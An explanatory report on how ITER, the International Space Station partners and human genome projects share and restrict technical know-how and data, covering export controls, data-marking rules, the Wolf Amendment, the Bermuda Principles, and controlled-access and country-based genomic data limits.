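ITER's staff in France see more of the whole machine than anyone else. Under the draft rules of 2006, ITER was to employ about half of them directly, on renewable five-year contracts, and the members were to lend the rest. ITER owns any inventions either group makes while working there. But it cannot keep their general understanding of how the parts fit together, which staff on loan take back to their national programmes.

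### One instrument from factory to site

*5.5.P4.US.01 Annex A* (Minihane, 2012), a contract annex for the US contribution, shows how drawings and people move in practice. It covers an instrument that sends laser beams through the hot gas to measure its density, along with related equipment, and sets out the management rules that ITER and the US project office had to follow.

Before asking companies for bids, the US office had to send ITER a description of the planned contracts, including their intellectual property terms. ITER had 15 days to object, and silence counted as approval. ITER's representatives could advise on the technical quality of the bids, but had to sign a confidentiality certificate before reading them.

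Next, in the design stage, the US office had to share computer models of the instrument and of the places where it would meet other equipment, in the version of the design software that ITER used. ITER needs these models to fit the instrument into the machine. Data used only for production could be in other formats if ITER agreed.

This is often the first point at which someone needs an export licence. The US labs had obtained licences to send technology to ITER, its members and their technical representatives, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory warned companies and universities that they were responsible for their own compliance. Design information that was already public needed no licence, but later design improvements and production know-how could need one. Oak Ridge advised suppliers to contact the Commerce Department before sending any equipment or controlled technology.

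Several groups could visit the American factory during production:

- ITER's staff could come to check quality. For other purposes, they normally had to ask at least 15 days ahead.
- Representatives of another member could come if its equipment had to connect to the instrument.
- French nuclear safety inspectors could visit, sometimes unannounced, if the part was important for safety.

Visitors from ITER and from other members normally had an American escort and agreed to confidentiality. Their nationality and employer also mattered, because US law can treat showing a foreigner controlled technology as an export, known as a "deemed export". A visitor might need a licence if their organisation was on a US restricted list, and any foreigner might need one if the technology was controlled for national security. The Americans wanted 60 to 90 days' notice for such visitors and for anyone from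 a "sensitive" country. These conditions also applied to the French inspectors, even though French law required ITER to accept their oversight.

Once the instrument had passed its factory tests, the supplier could ship it. If it was on a control list, the exporting government might ask ITER for an end-user certificate. Maas reported in December 2013 that ITER had issued 20 such certificates. After the instrument arrived, American staff helped to install and test it, and handed over the technical and quality documents.

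ITER also limits who can open files in its document system. It rated the contract annex unclassified, but the cover page still lists the groups allowed to read it, including ITER staff, the domestic agencies and the financial auditors. Even so, the annex is now on the public website of an American fusion laboratory.

### Delays, drawings and suspicion

The Council set up a working group on export control in June 2008, about eight months after the agreement took effect. Its chair, Michael Roberts of the US Department of Energy, called the task "a great challenge" in ITER's *The challenge of export control*, because each member had its own regulators and information moved constantly by computer, on paper and in conversation. About 30 ITER staff attended the first training course.

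The group had about 20 members, drawn from governments, domestic agencies and export control authorities. It could coordinate, but could not overrule anyone. Maas told the 2013 conference that it "will not interfere with due process" in a member state. Most of its early work was on lists:

- In April 2009 it finished draft policies for the Council, according to ITER's *Export Control Group meets in Washington* (2009).
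- By October 2010 ITER and the domestic agencies had drafted their lists of parts that might need licences. ITER then had to harmonise them, as Maas (2010), in *Export Control Working Group meets in Tokyo*, explained.
- In September 2011 the group reviewed the lists again in Shenzhen. It still had to work out how the members' different systems for classifying documents compared (ITER's *Training days at the Chinese Domestic Agency* (2011)).

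The group also looked at the test blanket modules, experimental sections of wall in which neutrons will turn lithium into tritium. A commercial plant would have to make its own tritium this way, so the modules are valuable as well as sensitive.

Delay was an early worry. Maas spent months comparing ITER's parts with national control lists, and said in ITER's *Anything to declare?* that the project could not afford to have an item "blocked by customs on its way to the ITER site". But the public accounts from these years do not describe any shipment held up by a licence, or any member refusing another a drawing. This is weak evidence that neither happened, because licensing decisions are usually confidential and ITER would have little reason to advertise a quarrel in its own newsletter. ITER had received about 6,000 documents by the end of 2013, which is better evidence that the system worked.

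American suspicion of some other members is easier to document. In its 2012 notice, Oak Ridge warned that several members had technical representatives with ties to "institutions of concern", a category for which US law imposes extra licensing requirements. It did not name the members. But the US laboratories obtained licences covering the representatives, so the government regulated their access rather than excluding them.

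Unease about China is clearest in the competition outside ITER. Desai and colleagues estimate that China put about $2 billion into fusion in 2023 and 2024, more than the United States did, and they describe a race to deploy the first power plants. They also mention a Chinese start-up that has openly discussed modelling its approach on an American company's. None of this shows that China has misused anything from ITER, but it makes the annex's commercial terms more important. Under those terms, an American owner of an ITER invention would have to offer China a licence on the same terms as everyone else. The US government could still stop the technical data from leaving the country, because Article 20 gives national export law priority.

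## How do the space station partners protect know-how from one another?

Each space station partner runs its own modules, so it has less to explain to the others than an ITER member does. The others mostly need to know how to connect to those modules and what could go wrong. The 1998 agreement has detailed rules for passing on this information, but American arms-export law made the exchange harder than the agreement implies.

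### Separate modules under separate laws

Under Articles 5 and 6 of the agreement, each partner owns, registers and has jurisdiction over the modules it provides. Ferrazzani and Farand, who worked for the European Space Agency (ESA) and witnessed the talks, write in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* (2014) that the United States was ready to claim jurisdiction over the entire station when negotiations began in the mid-1980s. The other governments objected, and after some months everyone accepted that several legal systems would coexist on board. *Analysis of the Legal Instruments Operating the ISS as the Most Complex* (Aoki, 2014), a Japanese paper, lists the alternatives then under discussion: American registration of the whole station, joint registration, and registration by an international organisation.

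Ferrazzani and Farand attribute the European position more to money than to secrecy. In the 1970s ESA built Spacelab, a laboratory that flew inside the American Space Shuttle. NASA managed the project and could impose changes, so ESA lost control of its costs and schedule. The Europeans did not want to repeat this on a much larger project.

Separate ownership also protects know-how. A partner can settle a design question alone if it concerns only that partner's module and the jointly agreed documents don't cover it, so the partner has no reason to show the others the technical work behind its decision. No partner may transfer a module to an outside state or company unless the others agree.

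NASA, however, probably knows more about each partner's modules than the other partners know about one another's, because the United States is responsible for fitting the whole station together and for its overall safety requirements. Each of the other partners' space agencies also has its own detailed memorandum with NASA, and NASA must be a party to every formal arrangement for carrying out the memoranda.

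### What partners have to share

Article 19, as reproduced by the Government of Canada, begins by requiring each partner to transfer the technical data and goods that both sides consider necessary for its space agency to do its part of the work, and to handle requests quickly. But no partner has to make a transfer that would break its own laws, so national export controls take precedence, as they do at ITER.

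The article then treats data differently according to how much it reveals. Data that partners need for interfaces (the places where parts meet), integration and safety should normally pass without restriction. If they also need detailed design, manufacturing or processing data, or the related software, for one of those purposes, the supplier must still provide it within the limits of its law, but may mark it. Most of a manufacturer's know-how stays out of these exchanges because nobody needs it to connect two modules safely.

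| Marking | What the recipient may do | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Export-controlled | Use the data or goods only for its agency's duties on the station | Any other user or purpose needs the supplying state's written permission |
| Proprietary | Use, copy or disclose the data only for the same duties | The same written permission |
| Classified | Whatever the two sides agree | Both must consent; the supplier may insist on a separate security agreement, and may refuse if the recipient's law cannot keep sensitive patent applications secret |

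The supplier may write the restrictions in the first two rows into its notice, and it can add others. The receiving government must make sure that its agency and contractors obey the notice, usually by putting the same terms into their contracts. It must protect classified material at least as well as the supplier does. Anything sent to ESA counts as sent to all the European partner states and ESA's station contractors, unless the sender specifies otherwise.

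A station partner that receives marked data, such as a drawing, may use it only as the notice describes. An ITER member, by contrast, can use the project's inventions in its own fusion research. The station partner must keep protecting the marked data even if it leaves the partnership.

The agreement does not provide for inspections to check that recipients comply. A partner that suspects misuse can demand consultations, and the dispute can go to arbitration only if both sides agree.

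In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to study a Shuttle flight to a Soviet Salyut station, but the flight never took place, partly because American officials feared technology transfer. Aoki suggests that effective safeguards in the agreement might have helped a little, but thinks the more basic cause was the collapse in relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1994 NASA and the Russian space agency signed an interim agreement on Russia's entry into the space station partnership, which required them to exchange necessary data, subject to national law. According to Ferrazzani and Farand, space agencies have since reused the station's data clauses in many other projects.

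### How the rules apply to a docking mechanism

Docking was one of the first problems the United States and the Soviet Union had to solve together in space. For the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, they developed a compatible docking system so that their crews could visit each other's craft.

Suppose that Japan builds a cargo craft to dock at an American port on the station. Its engineers need the diameter of the docking ring, the positions of the latches, the speed at which the craft may touch the ring and the layout of the electrical connectors. This is all interface data, which NASA would normally send without restriction. The station partners published a common docking standard in 2010, so any country or company can look up much of this information.

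The Japanese engineers must also be sure that a faulty command from their craft cannot open the latches while the crew is unloading it. Test results from NASA may be enough. If the engineers need to examine the software that drives the latches, they are asking for detailed design data for a safety purpose, and NASA can provide the software marked as export-controlled.

The Japanese space agency may then pass the software to the company building the craft, under a contract with the same restrictions. If that company later wants to use the software in a satellite, it needs written permission from the US government, through NASA. The company that makes the port's seals may have a secret manufacturing process, but NASA can decline to share that process because Japan does not need to make seals. If the port had a classified sensor, NASA would not have to release any details about it.

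If the American latch maker wants to telephone the Japanese contractor directly, Article 19 calls only for their governments to make their best efforts to authorize the exchange quickly. Otherwise the companies have to rely on national law. This turned out to be a serious gap, because contractors did much of NASA's work on the station.

### Who decides what is peaceful, and where an invention was made

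The agreement reserves the station for peaceful purposes but does not define them. Article 9(3)(b) lets the partner that provides a module decide whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. Japan can refuse to host an American experiment in Kibo, its laboratory, if it considers the experiment military, but it cannot stop NASA from running the same experiment in an American module. A partner that supplies shared resources, such as electricity, also cannot withhold them because it objects to what another partner is doing.

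When the governments signed the first station agreement in 1988, they also exchanged letters confirming that a partner could keep another's experiment out of its laboratory on the basis of its own interpretation of "peaceful purposes". In 1998, the United States and Russia exchanged letters nearly identical to those of 1988 with the other three partners. Ferrazzani and Farand present the letters as a way to deal with a political problem without rewriting a balanced text.

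The arrangement means the partners don't have to agree on a definition, which they might never have been able to do. But it protects each partner only from hosting work it objects to. A government worried about military research in another partner's module can do little more than ask for consultations.

Article 21 uses the same division by module for patents. An invention made on board counts as made in the territory of the state that registered the module. If an American astronaut invents something in Kibo, it counts as made in Japan. Any European partner state may treat an invention made in Europe's laboratory as made on its own territory, but an owner cannot collect damages for the same infringement in more than one of those states.

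This rule settles where an invention was made, while national law and contracts decide who owns it. The American astronaut could still apply for patents in several countries. Abendschein and Jorgenson (2008), in *The Global Exploration Strategy*, also note that the partners kept the right to sue over intellectual property, although they waived most other claims against each other for damage. If someone copied a company's patented device in orbit, the company would therefore know which country's patent law applied.

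Secrecy laws could have undermined this, because many governments can delay or block a patent application that might reveal something useful to an enemy. Under Article 21(3), Japan could not use such a law to stop the American astronaut from applying at home, because the United States has its own system for keeping sensitive applications secret. The country that receives the first application may still control its secrecy and restrict further filings. Congress had to change US law to comply with Article 21(3), according to *Status of Multilateral Space Agreements in International and United States Law* (Gantt, 2002).

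### The burden of American arms-export rules

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the US State Department's export rules for military items. They are stricter than the Commerce Department's dual-use rules, and they continue to apply abroad, so a European company that receives a controlled American part needs US permission to pass it on. The United States treated most of its civil spacecraft as munitions, although other spacefaring countries generally treated such spacecraft as dual-use. In 1996 it moved commercial communications satellites to the dual-use rules, but soon reversed the decision.

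The reversal followed a failed Chinese launch of an American-built satellite, also in 1996. Two American companies, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate the accident, and a congressional committee concluded that they had deliberately given China technical information. Some of it may have improved Chinese missiles. Congress responded by returning commercial satellites to the State Department's control from March 1999.

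The station got a partial exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Supplement No. 1 to Part 774 Category 9* (2012) placed the station and its specific hardware under the milder dual-use rules. The data needed for detailed design or manufacture stayed under ITAR, as did all technical data for launching the station. American companies could still share enough data under the dual-use rules to show that a part met requirements such as performance and reliability. Article 19 similarly gives detailed design and manufacturing data more protection than the information needed to make the parts work together.

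Even so, the rules caused trouble in 2007, as ESA prepared to send its first Automated Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed cargo ship, to the station. ITAR treated the ship as a defence article, even though it was European and carried supplies. American contractors therefore needed Technical Assistance Agreements, which permit companies to share controlled information with foreigners, before they could discuss the ship's technical data with their European counterparts (Export Law Blog (2007)). The other partners considered these agreements redundant and objected to signing them.

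An independent safety task force ordered by Congress warned that the restrictions were "a threat to the safe and successful integration and operations" of the station. The task force said that contractors, who made up most of the operations workforce, had to be able to talk directly to the partners' teams (*Final Report of the International Space Station Independent Safety Task Force*, SpaceRef, 2007). It asked the State Department for an exemption by that summer. The House Science Committee repeated the warning in its papers for a July hearing.

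NASA had already requested relief from the export rules in December 2006. Its head, Michael Griffin, had raised the matter with the Secretary of State, but SpaceNews reported that he had received no reply. Meanwhile, NASA assigned more of the work to civil servants because the rules let them speak more freely to foreigners than contractors could. William Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's space operations, said the partners had won some freedom to exchange data at the start of the programme, but the restrictions had "crept back" (Berger (2007), in *Export Rules Boost U.S. Civil Servant Role in ATV Mission*).

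It is hard to judge how dangerous this was. The task force found the station's safety programme sound overall, Gerstenmaier played down the likely effects, and the cargo ship docked successfully in April 2008. There is better evidence of harm from another NASA project, a $110 million test of automated rendezvous that failed in 2005. NASA's investigators partly blamed poor communication with a British supplier of navigation equipment. They traced this to "perceived restrictions" in export rules, which often lead people to say less than the law allows when they are unsure what is permitted.

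NASA also tried to reduce the need for such conversations. Abendschein and Jorgenson describe its "clean interface" approach, which uses standard connections between components to keep technical discussion with foreign partners to a minimum. They thought it worked less well than earlier, closer collaboration, and that a mission like Cassini-Huygens, the joint American and European probe to Saturn, might not succeed as well if it started under these conditions. Export rules also affected which country built what. For the James Webb Space Telescope, NASA dropped plans for Europeans to build the spacecraft that carries the instruments and used an American one, so that sensitive American instruments could be fitted in the United States. This limited the transfer of American technology, but European engineers lost a share of the work.

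In response, European companies stopped buying American parts. The European Union planned to avoid them wherever possible in Galileo, its €3.4 billion satellite navigation system, and one manufacturer advertised a satellite platform free of ITAR components. *The First Barrier*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, also found that European companies were choosing to avoid US controls. By one 2008 estimate, American component makers were losing about $600 million a year. The controls kept some know-how in the United States but also gave allies a reason to develop their own.

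### Changes to the rules

After a presidential directive in January 2008, the State Department's average licensing time for space and missile technical assistance agreements fell from about six months to between 35 and 47 days. The larger change came in May 2014, when the State Department (2014) rewrote its spacecraft category to describe more precisely what needed military control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) moved items that no longer needed military control to the dual-use rules.

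The dual-use rules now include a licence exception for the station and for other official programmes with foreign governments. Support contractors can use the part covering official programmes if they work in a US government facility or under a government employee's direct supervision, according to the current regulation, the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. This would have helped with some of the conversations that worried the safety task force, but only where ITAR did not control the information.

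In 2024 the State Department also proposed to remove commercial spacecraft with cooperative docking systems from ITAR. It would add a control on craft that can dock with an object that is not cooperating, an ability that could also serve to seize or damage another country's satellite. Zhang (2024), in *US Relaxing Space Export Controls*, describes other changes from that autumn:

- The Commerce Department widened its station category to include commercial space habitats, which NASA wants to use once the station retires.
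- It made clear that its licence exception covers exports under certain NASA agreements, of which more than 600 are with foreign entities.
- The State Department proposed a licence exemption for four programmes, including the Orion crew capsule and the planned Lunar Gateway station, but not for launch vehicles, because the same technology can launch missiles.

The changes treat Russia differently from the other station partners. The Commerce Department reclassified some minor parts, such as temperature sensors and cable assemblies, so that they could go without a licence to most countries, but not to Russia, China or Venezuela. The US government therefore still restricts the sale of cable assemblies to Russia, even though Russian and American modules can be connected to each other.

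### China and the Wolf Amendment

China has never been a station partner, and the agreement makes it hard for any new state to join because it has no general clause for admitting one, although further ESA members can join through the European partner. Admitting Russia took 15 rounds of negotiation between April 1994 and December 1996, even though the existing partners had invited it. China would need the consent of every government in the partnership. An outsider that only wanted to use a laboratory would also need every partner's consent.

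US arms-export rules were another obstacle, because the State Department's policy is to refuse ITAR licences for China. In 2011 Congress went further by attaching the Wolf Amendment, named after the Republican congressman Frank Wolf, to NASA's budget. It bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting Chinese visitors at NASA sites. Wolf's reasons were Chinese espionage and China's human rights record.

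NASA can seek clearance from Congress for a particular activity, but in practice the Wolf Amendment has stopped talks about cooperation between NASA and China's space agency, according to Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*. The amendment does not forbid all contact. In 2017, a Beijing university paid an American company to send a small experiment to the station, without a joint project with NASA.

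Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute, a Washington think tank, defended the amendment at the debate that Payload reported. He argued that China's military is closely involved in its civil space programme, including research at leading universities, and that visitors to China would have to worry about cyberattacks. He also rejected the comparison with Cold War cooperation because he thinks the Soviets valued transparency more than China does.

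Dan Hart of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, wanted Congress to repeal the amendment. He called it redundant, because ITAR already protects sensitive technology, and out of touch, because companies such as Apple and Tesla work with China anyway. He also argued that small civil projects could lead to diplomacy, but that under the amendment even a small project requires a major change of policy.

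Cheng's concern about the military is serious, but the contrast with the Soviet Union seems weak. Aoki notes that NASA's official partner in the 1970s was the Soviet Academy of Sciences, reportedly so that Moscow did not have to identify the body running a project, which was often military. The two countries still docked their spacecraft. Hart is right that ITAR covers most of the technology the United States would want to protect. But the amendment also covers planning and meetings that involve no controlled technology, so it is redundant only if the sole aim is to prevent leaks. Repeal seems unlikely for now, since the leaders of the space committees in both houses supported the amendment at the time of the debate.

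China has built its own station, Tiangong. Its three main modules were in orbit by the end of 2022, and crews have lived there continuously since June of that year. In 1992 China's leaders approved a crewed programme with a station as its eventual goal, and in 2010 they approved the station project itself, so the Wolf Amendment cannot have been the original reason for building it. But China can now offer other countries a laboratory. In 2019 it and the United Nations selected experiments for Tiangong involving institutions from 17 countries, and in 2025 it agreed to train astronauts from Pakistan for a visit.

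## How did human genome projects move from open release to controlled access?

Unlike the space station partners, who tell one another little about how their modules work, the Human Genome Project's laboratories promised to put new DNA sequences online within about a day, free for anyone to use. Later genome projects also collected medical information about the people who gave DNA, so their funders began to check who wanted the data and for what purpose. In 2025 the US government went further and barred institutions in six countries from its main databases, regardless of their research.

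### The Bermuda Principles

A DNA sequence is a long string made up of four chemical letters. In the early 1990s most biologists released sequences only when they published a paper, and the Human Genome Project's American funders let them hold data for up to six months. In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, invited about 50 scientists and officials to Bermuda to plan the project's main phase. They agreed that large sequencing centres should release every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters automatically, "preferably daily", and send finished sequences to the public databases at once.

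*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to the biologists who studied a nematode worm. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led the sequencing of the worm's genome, had found that laboratories worked better when they could see each other's unfinished data. The laboratories avoided sequencing the same stretch twice, caught mistakes sooner and knew who was falling behind. Daily release also stopped the largest centres from exploiting the data before anyone else could.

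The other reason for open release was to prevent patents. In 1991 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the project's largest funder, applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments of unknown function. It later gave up, but several companies were trying the same thing. Publishing a sequence makes it very hard to patent on its own, because it then counts as already known. Some drug companies also wanted sequences made public, because they feared having to buy permission from dozens of patent holders before they could start work. According to *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*, Merck put an initial $10 million into public sequencing of gene fragments in 1994.

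One participant said many of those at the meeting were uncomfortable with "baring their soul on a nightly basis". Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist, boycotted the meeting. He favoured open data, but thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check that its machines were working properly. In practice the 24-hour deadline was often just a goal, and in 1997 some centres still released data only every three months because of technical problems.

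### How the funders enforced it

The principles had no legal force, and many of the people who endorsed them had no authority to commit their governments. But NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for about 90% of the human sequencing, and both soon made rapid release a condition of their grants. NIH could not forbid patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American grant recipients keep the rights to their inventions. It could only warn that raw sequence was "an inappropriate material for patent filing" and monitor the laboratories it funded.

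The other countries had more to lose from daily release. An American inventor could still apply for a patent up to a year after publishing, but in Europe publishing first usually ruled out a patent. The German research ministry had also promised a group of eight companies early access to its laboratories' data. Researchers could keep data confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had three months of privileged access.

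In March 1997 the heads of the two American genome programmes wrote to the ministry that Germany was "not, in fact, participating" in the project if the ministry kept these restrictions. André Rosenthal, who led Germany's sequencing consortium, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly 20 million marks unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted the consortium from the early-access rule. The ministry later said it could not trace a single patent to the policy.

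Japan received a similar letter in 1998, because its science agency was checking finished sequences for about three months before releasing them. The agency never adopted a new written policy but informally let its scientists comply. France's national sequencing centre applied daily release to its own projects but could not impose it on outside partners. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accept the rule.

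The ITER agreement needed the consent of seven governments, while the Bermuda Principles needed the consent of only two funders. Maxson Jones and colleagues point out that these two could have sequenced the whole genome without the other partners. This made the rule quick to adopt and effective, but Aristides Patrinos, who ran the US Energy Department's part of the project and signed both letters, later said that the principles had sounded "like a declaration of war" to those whose governments thought differently.

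### The contest with Celera

In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome faster and more cheaply than the public project. It planned to sell subscriptions to its database, patent a limited number of valuable genes and release data every three months. When the project objected to the delay, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", as *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* recounts.

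Some Americans asked why taxpayers should keep funding the public project. At a congressional hearing that June, its leaders argued that it should continue because it released data daily, while Celera could change its mind about publishing at any time. They also moved most of the sequencing to five large centres and brought the completion date forward from 2005 to 2003. Open release put the public project at a disadvantage in the race, because Celera could use everything the public laboratories released and did so in assembling its own genome.

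The two sides announced a tie in June 2000 and published in February 2001. *Science* agreed to publish Celera's paper without requiring the company to put its data in a public database. Smaglik (2000) reported the terms:

- Publicly funded scientists could download up to a million letters, about one three-thousandth of the genome, without signing an agreement.
- Privately funded users had to promise not to commercialise their results or redistribute the data.

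Celera stopped selling subscriptions in 2005 and gave its 30 billion letters of human, rat and mouse data to GenBank, the American public database, according to The Scientist's *Dueling Databases*.

The economist Heidi Williams found in *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012) that Celera's control over the genes it sequenced first reduced later research and product development on them by 20 to 30%. That control lasted at most two years, until the public project sequenced the genes again. The result held up across several methods of analysis, which matters because companies might have picked the most promising genes first, distorting a simple comparison. Most of the harm probably came from the database terms rather than patents, since Maxson Jones and colleagues count only 15 DNA patents that Venter received from human sequencing, mostly from work before Celera.

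### A licence to keep the data open

The public project had also considered making users accept a contract barring them from restricting others' access to the data. The next large project, the International HapMap Project, tried this. It began in 2002 and mapped common patterns of genetic variation in 270 people from China, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. Its organisers feared that a company might combine the free data with its own, patent the result and then prevent others from using HapMap.

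Anyone who wanted data on individuals' genetic variants had to click to accept a free licence with two conditions. Users could not restrict other people's use of the data, and could share them only with people who had accepted the same licence. The second condition was necessary because a licence binds only those who agree to it, but it also kept the data out of public databases, which did not require users to accept a licence.

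The consortium dropped the licence in December 2004 because it concluded that the patterns had become too obvious to patent, according to *International HapMap Consortium Widens Data Access* (2004), an announcement from NIH's genome institute, NHGRI. By then the project had released data on about a million variants, a company had published 1.6 million more, and better methods had made the patterns easy to work out. The licence had been useful for the short period when a company could still have patented them.

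### Who gets the credit

Researchers who release data early may see someone else publish the first analysis. The Wellcome Trust called another meeting about this in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003. Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003) extended rapid release to "community resource projects", which exist mainly to produce data for others. It gave duties to everyone involved:

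- Funders should require free release and pay for the databases.
- Producers should release good data immediately and publish a description of their plans.
- Users should cite the producers and respect their wish to publish first.

The last duty was voluntary. Participants at the meeting decided against enforceable restrictions because such restrictions would defeat the purpose of releasing the data, and they told producers to accept occasional bad behaviour as a necessary risk.

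A meeting in Toronto in May 2009 recommended early release for other large reference datasets, including proteins, chemical structures and some clinical collections. Data producers could ask for time, ideally no more than a year, to publish the first overall analysis. Scientists testing a particular hypothesis could wait to release their data until their paper came out. The participants also discussed how to protect the privacy of the people whose data they were sharing, which had mattered less in 1996.

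### What pooled data can reveal

The original project had published a composite sequence from anonymous donors, and HapMap had collected no medical information. Studies of disease genes are more sensitive because they compare people who have a disease with people who do not, at hundreds of thousands of places where human DNA commonly varies. NIH already restricted access to the individual records from such studies, but it openly posted summary results showing how common each variant was in each group, because averaging over many people seemed to hide every individual.

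Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it did not. They were working on forensic samples that contain DNA from many people, and wanted to know whether one particular person had contributed. The test needs that person's own DNA profile, the frequencies in the mixture, and the frequencies in a reference population of similar ancestry. At each variant it calculates:

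D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

Y is the share of the person's two copies that carry the variant (0, 0.5 or 1), P is the variant's frequency in the reference population, and M is its frequency in the mixture. D is positive when the person resembles the mixture more than the population. If both of a woman's copies carry a variant with a frequency of 40% in the population and 42% in the mixture, D is 0.60 − 0.58, or 0.02.

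A single result like this is very weak evidence, because chance can easily produce it. Over many thousands of variants, however, the positive and negative values should roughly cancel out if the woman is not in the mixture. If she is, they add up to a small but consistent excess, which an ordinary statistical test can detect.

The team developed the theory, found its limits in simulations and then tried it on real mixtures of DNA. The method could identify people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the total. The same calculation works on published frequencies, so someone who already had a person's DNA profile might learn that the person was in a group with a condition such as schizophrenia. The danger is limited because the test can't identify someone without their DNA profile, and a badly matched reference population can produce false positives.

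In August 2008, NIH moved summary results from its public sites to controlled access, and the Wellcome Trust's large disease study did the same. NIH reopened the summaries from most studies in November 2018, having decided that their scientific value outweighed the small risk to privacy. Institutions can still ask NIH to restrict summaries they consider sensitive, such as those from a small, isolated community or on a stigmatised condition. Individual records stayed under controlled access throughout.

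### Applying for controlled data

NIH's main database for such records is dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. A researcher who wants to use it goes through several steps:

1. Application: a senior researcher describes the project and lists the datasets and colleagues involved. An official of their institution must sign too, which makes the institution answerable.
2. Review: a data access committee of government staff compares the project with what the participants consented to. If they agreed only to diabetes research, the committee should refuse a study of depression.
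3. Conditions: the researcher and institution agree to use the data only for the approved project, keep them secure, and neither pass them on nor try to identify anyone.
4. Oversight: approval lasts a year. Users must report on their work to renew it, tell NIH promptly about any breach, and destroy their copies when the project ends.
5. Penalties: NIH can suspend or end access. The user's employer may also take action.

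The early record suggests that review need not be slow. One of the first committees, which handled six studies of mental illness, diabetes and other conditions, received 945 requests by the end of 2011 and approved 749. The median time from receipt to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to eight in 2011. These times do not include the work applicants did beforehand to fill in the forms and get their institution's signature.

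The same committee recorded eight breaches involving nine users. Most were procedural, and none exposed a participant's identity. But NIH depends heavily on users and their institutions to report problems, so it may have missed others. In a more serious case, NIH cut off data access for a psychologist at Cleveland State University who had used its data for work on race and intelligence outside the approved project. The university dismissed the psychologist in 2022, after the results had been published.

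NIH has since tightened the system. In September 2025 it set common standards for access and security across its controlled databases, and that December NIH (2025) proposed revising its whole genomic data policy to fit the newer rules. NIH also limits the use of controlled data for generative AI models, according to a University of Pittsburgh notice to its researchers. These limits close a possible way around the ban on sharing, since a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

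### Control by country

A data access committee judges whether a particular project is acceptable. Governments have added rules based on where the researcher works or who controls the institution. They mainly worry that a foreign state might exploit information about their population, which is a different danger from someone using a pathogen's sequence to make the pathogen.

China restricted exports of its citizens' genetic material in 1998 and tightened the rules in 2019. Foreign organisations may not collect samples in China themselves or send them abroad. They need a Chinese partner, and most joint research requires official approval or notification. Under rules from 2023, a Chinese institution must pass a security review before it gives foreigners genome sequences from more than 500 people. If joint research leads to a patent, the Chinese and foreign partners must own it jointly, whereas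 at ITER the inventing party owns the patent and licenses it to the others.

The American rules are newer:

| Rule | In force since | What it restricts | Who cannot have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH bar on data access | 4 April 2025 | NIH's controlled-access databases | Institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela |
| Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data | 8 April 2025 | Deals giving access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans, or to samples that could yield such data | The same countries, and companies or people closely tied to them |
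| NIH policy on specimens | 24 October 2025 | Blood, tissue and other samples from Americans, held with NIH support | Institutions and other parties in the same countries |

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced the bar on database access from China, Russia and other countries two days before it took effect. An NIH spokesperson said the agency was also ending "any remaining ongoing projects" in those countries, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*. The bar depends on the institution's location, so a Chinese citizen working in Los Angeles can still apply, while an American at a university in Shanghai cannot. The deemed export rule for controlled technology depends instead on the person's citizenship or permanent residence.

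The Justice Department's rule applies even to data without names. It exempts research under federal grants, so NIH's policies matter most for the scientists NIH funds. According to UCSF's *NIH Policy on Enhancing Security Measures for Human Biospecimens (NOT-OD-25-160)*, the specimens policy also covers samples that nobody could trace to a donor, and it has only narrow exceptions. Anyone who uses an exception must record what they shared. The policy formally applies to new and continuing grants, but NIH expects researchers to consider the same risks with samples from older grants (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

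Universities were still adjusting in late 2026. On 23 October the University of California, Los Angeles announced a review process for data going to certain countries, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026). The same month GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called on NIH in *Research Security* to better manage the risk of foreign interference.

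The argument for these limits is that a user's signed promise may offer little protection if the user's government can demand the data. American officials also cite China's domestic use of genetics. On 28 October 2026 the United States banned imports from three Chinese genomics companies, which it accused of collecting genetic material used to track persecuted minorities in Xinjiang (Oduah (2026), in *US bans imports from Chinese genomics companies*). However, that accusation concerns samples from people in China. In its April 2025 notice, NIH mentioned no case in which a Chinese institution misused NIH data.

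The restrictions affect research with little obvious connection to security. The closed databases cover cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development, among other subjects, and one held cancer statistics that scientists in China used heavily. Many American scientists have objected to a broader White House budget office plan to extend the Wolf Amendment's limits on NASA to all federally funded science. A *Washington Post* analysis found that about 88% of 50,000 public comments were negative, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. As of August, the plan was due to take effect in December 2026. A project like HapMap, which pooled blood samples from China and the United States, would now face limits from both governments.

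### Copies that stay where they are

These rules cannot recover data that someone has already downloaded. The open sequences from the Human Genome Project are in American, European and Japanese databases that exchange new entries daily, and in many private copies, so no government could withdraw them now. With controlled data, NIH can end a project and demand that the user destroy the files, but it has no practical way to confirm that a user in Beijing has done so.

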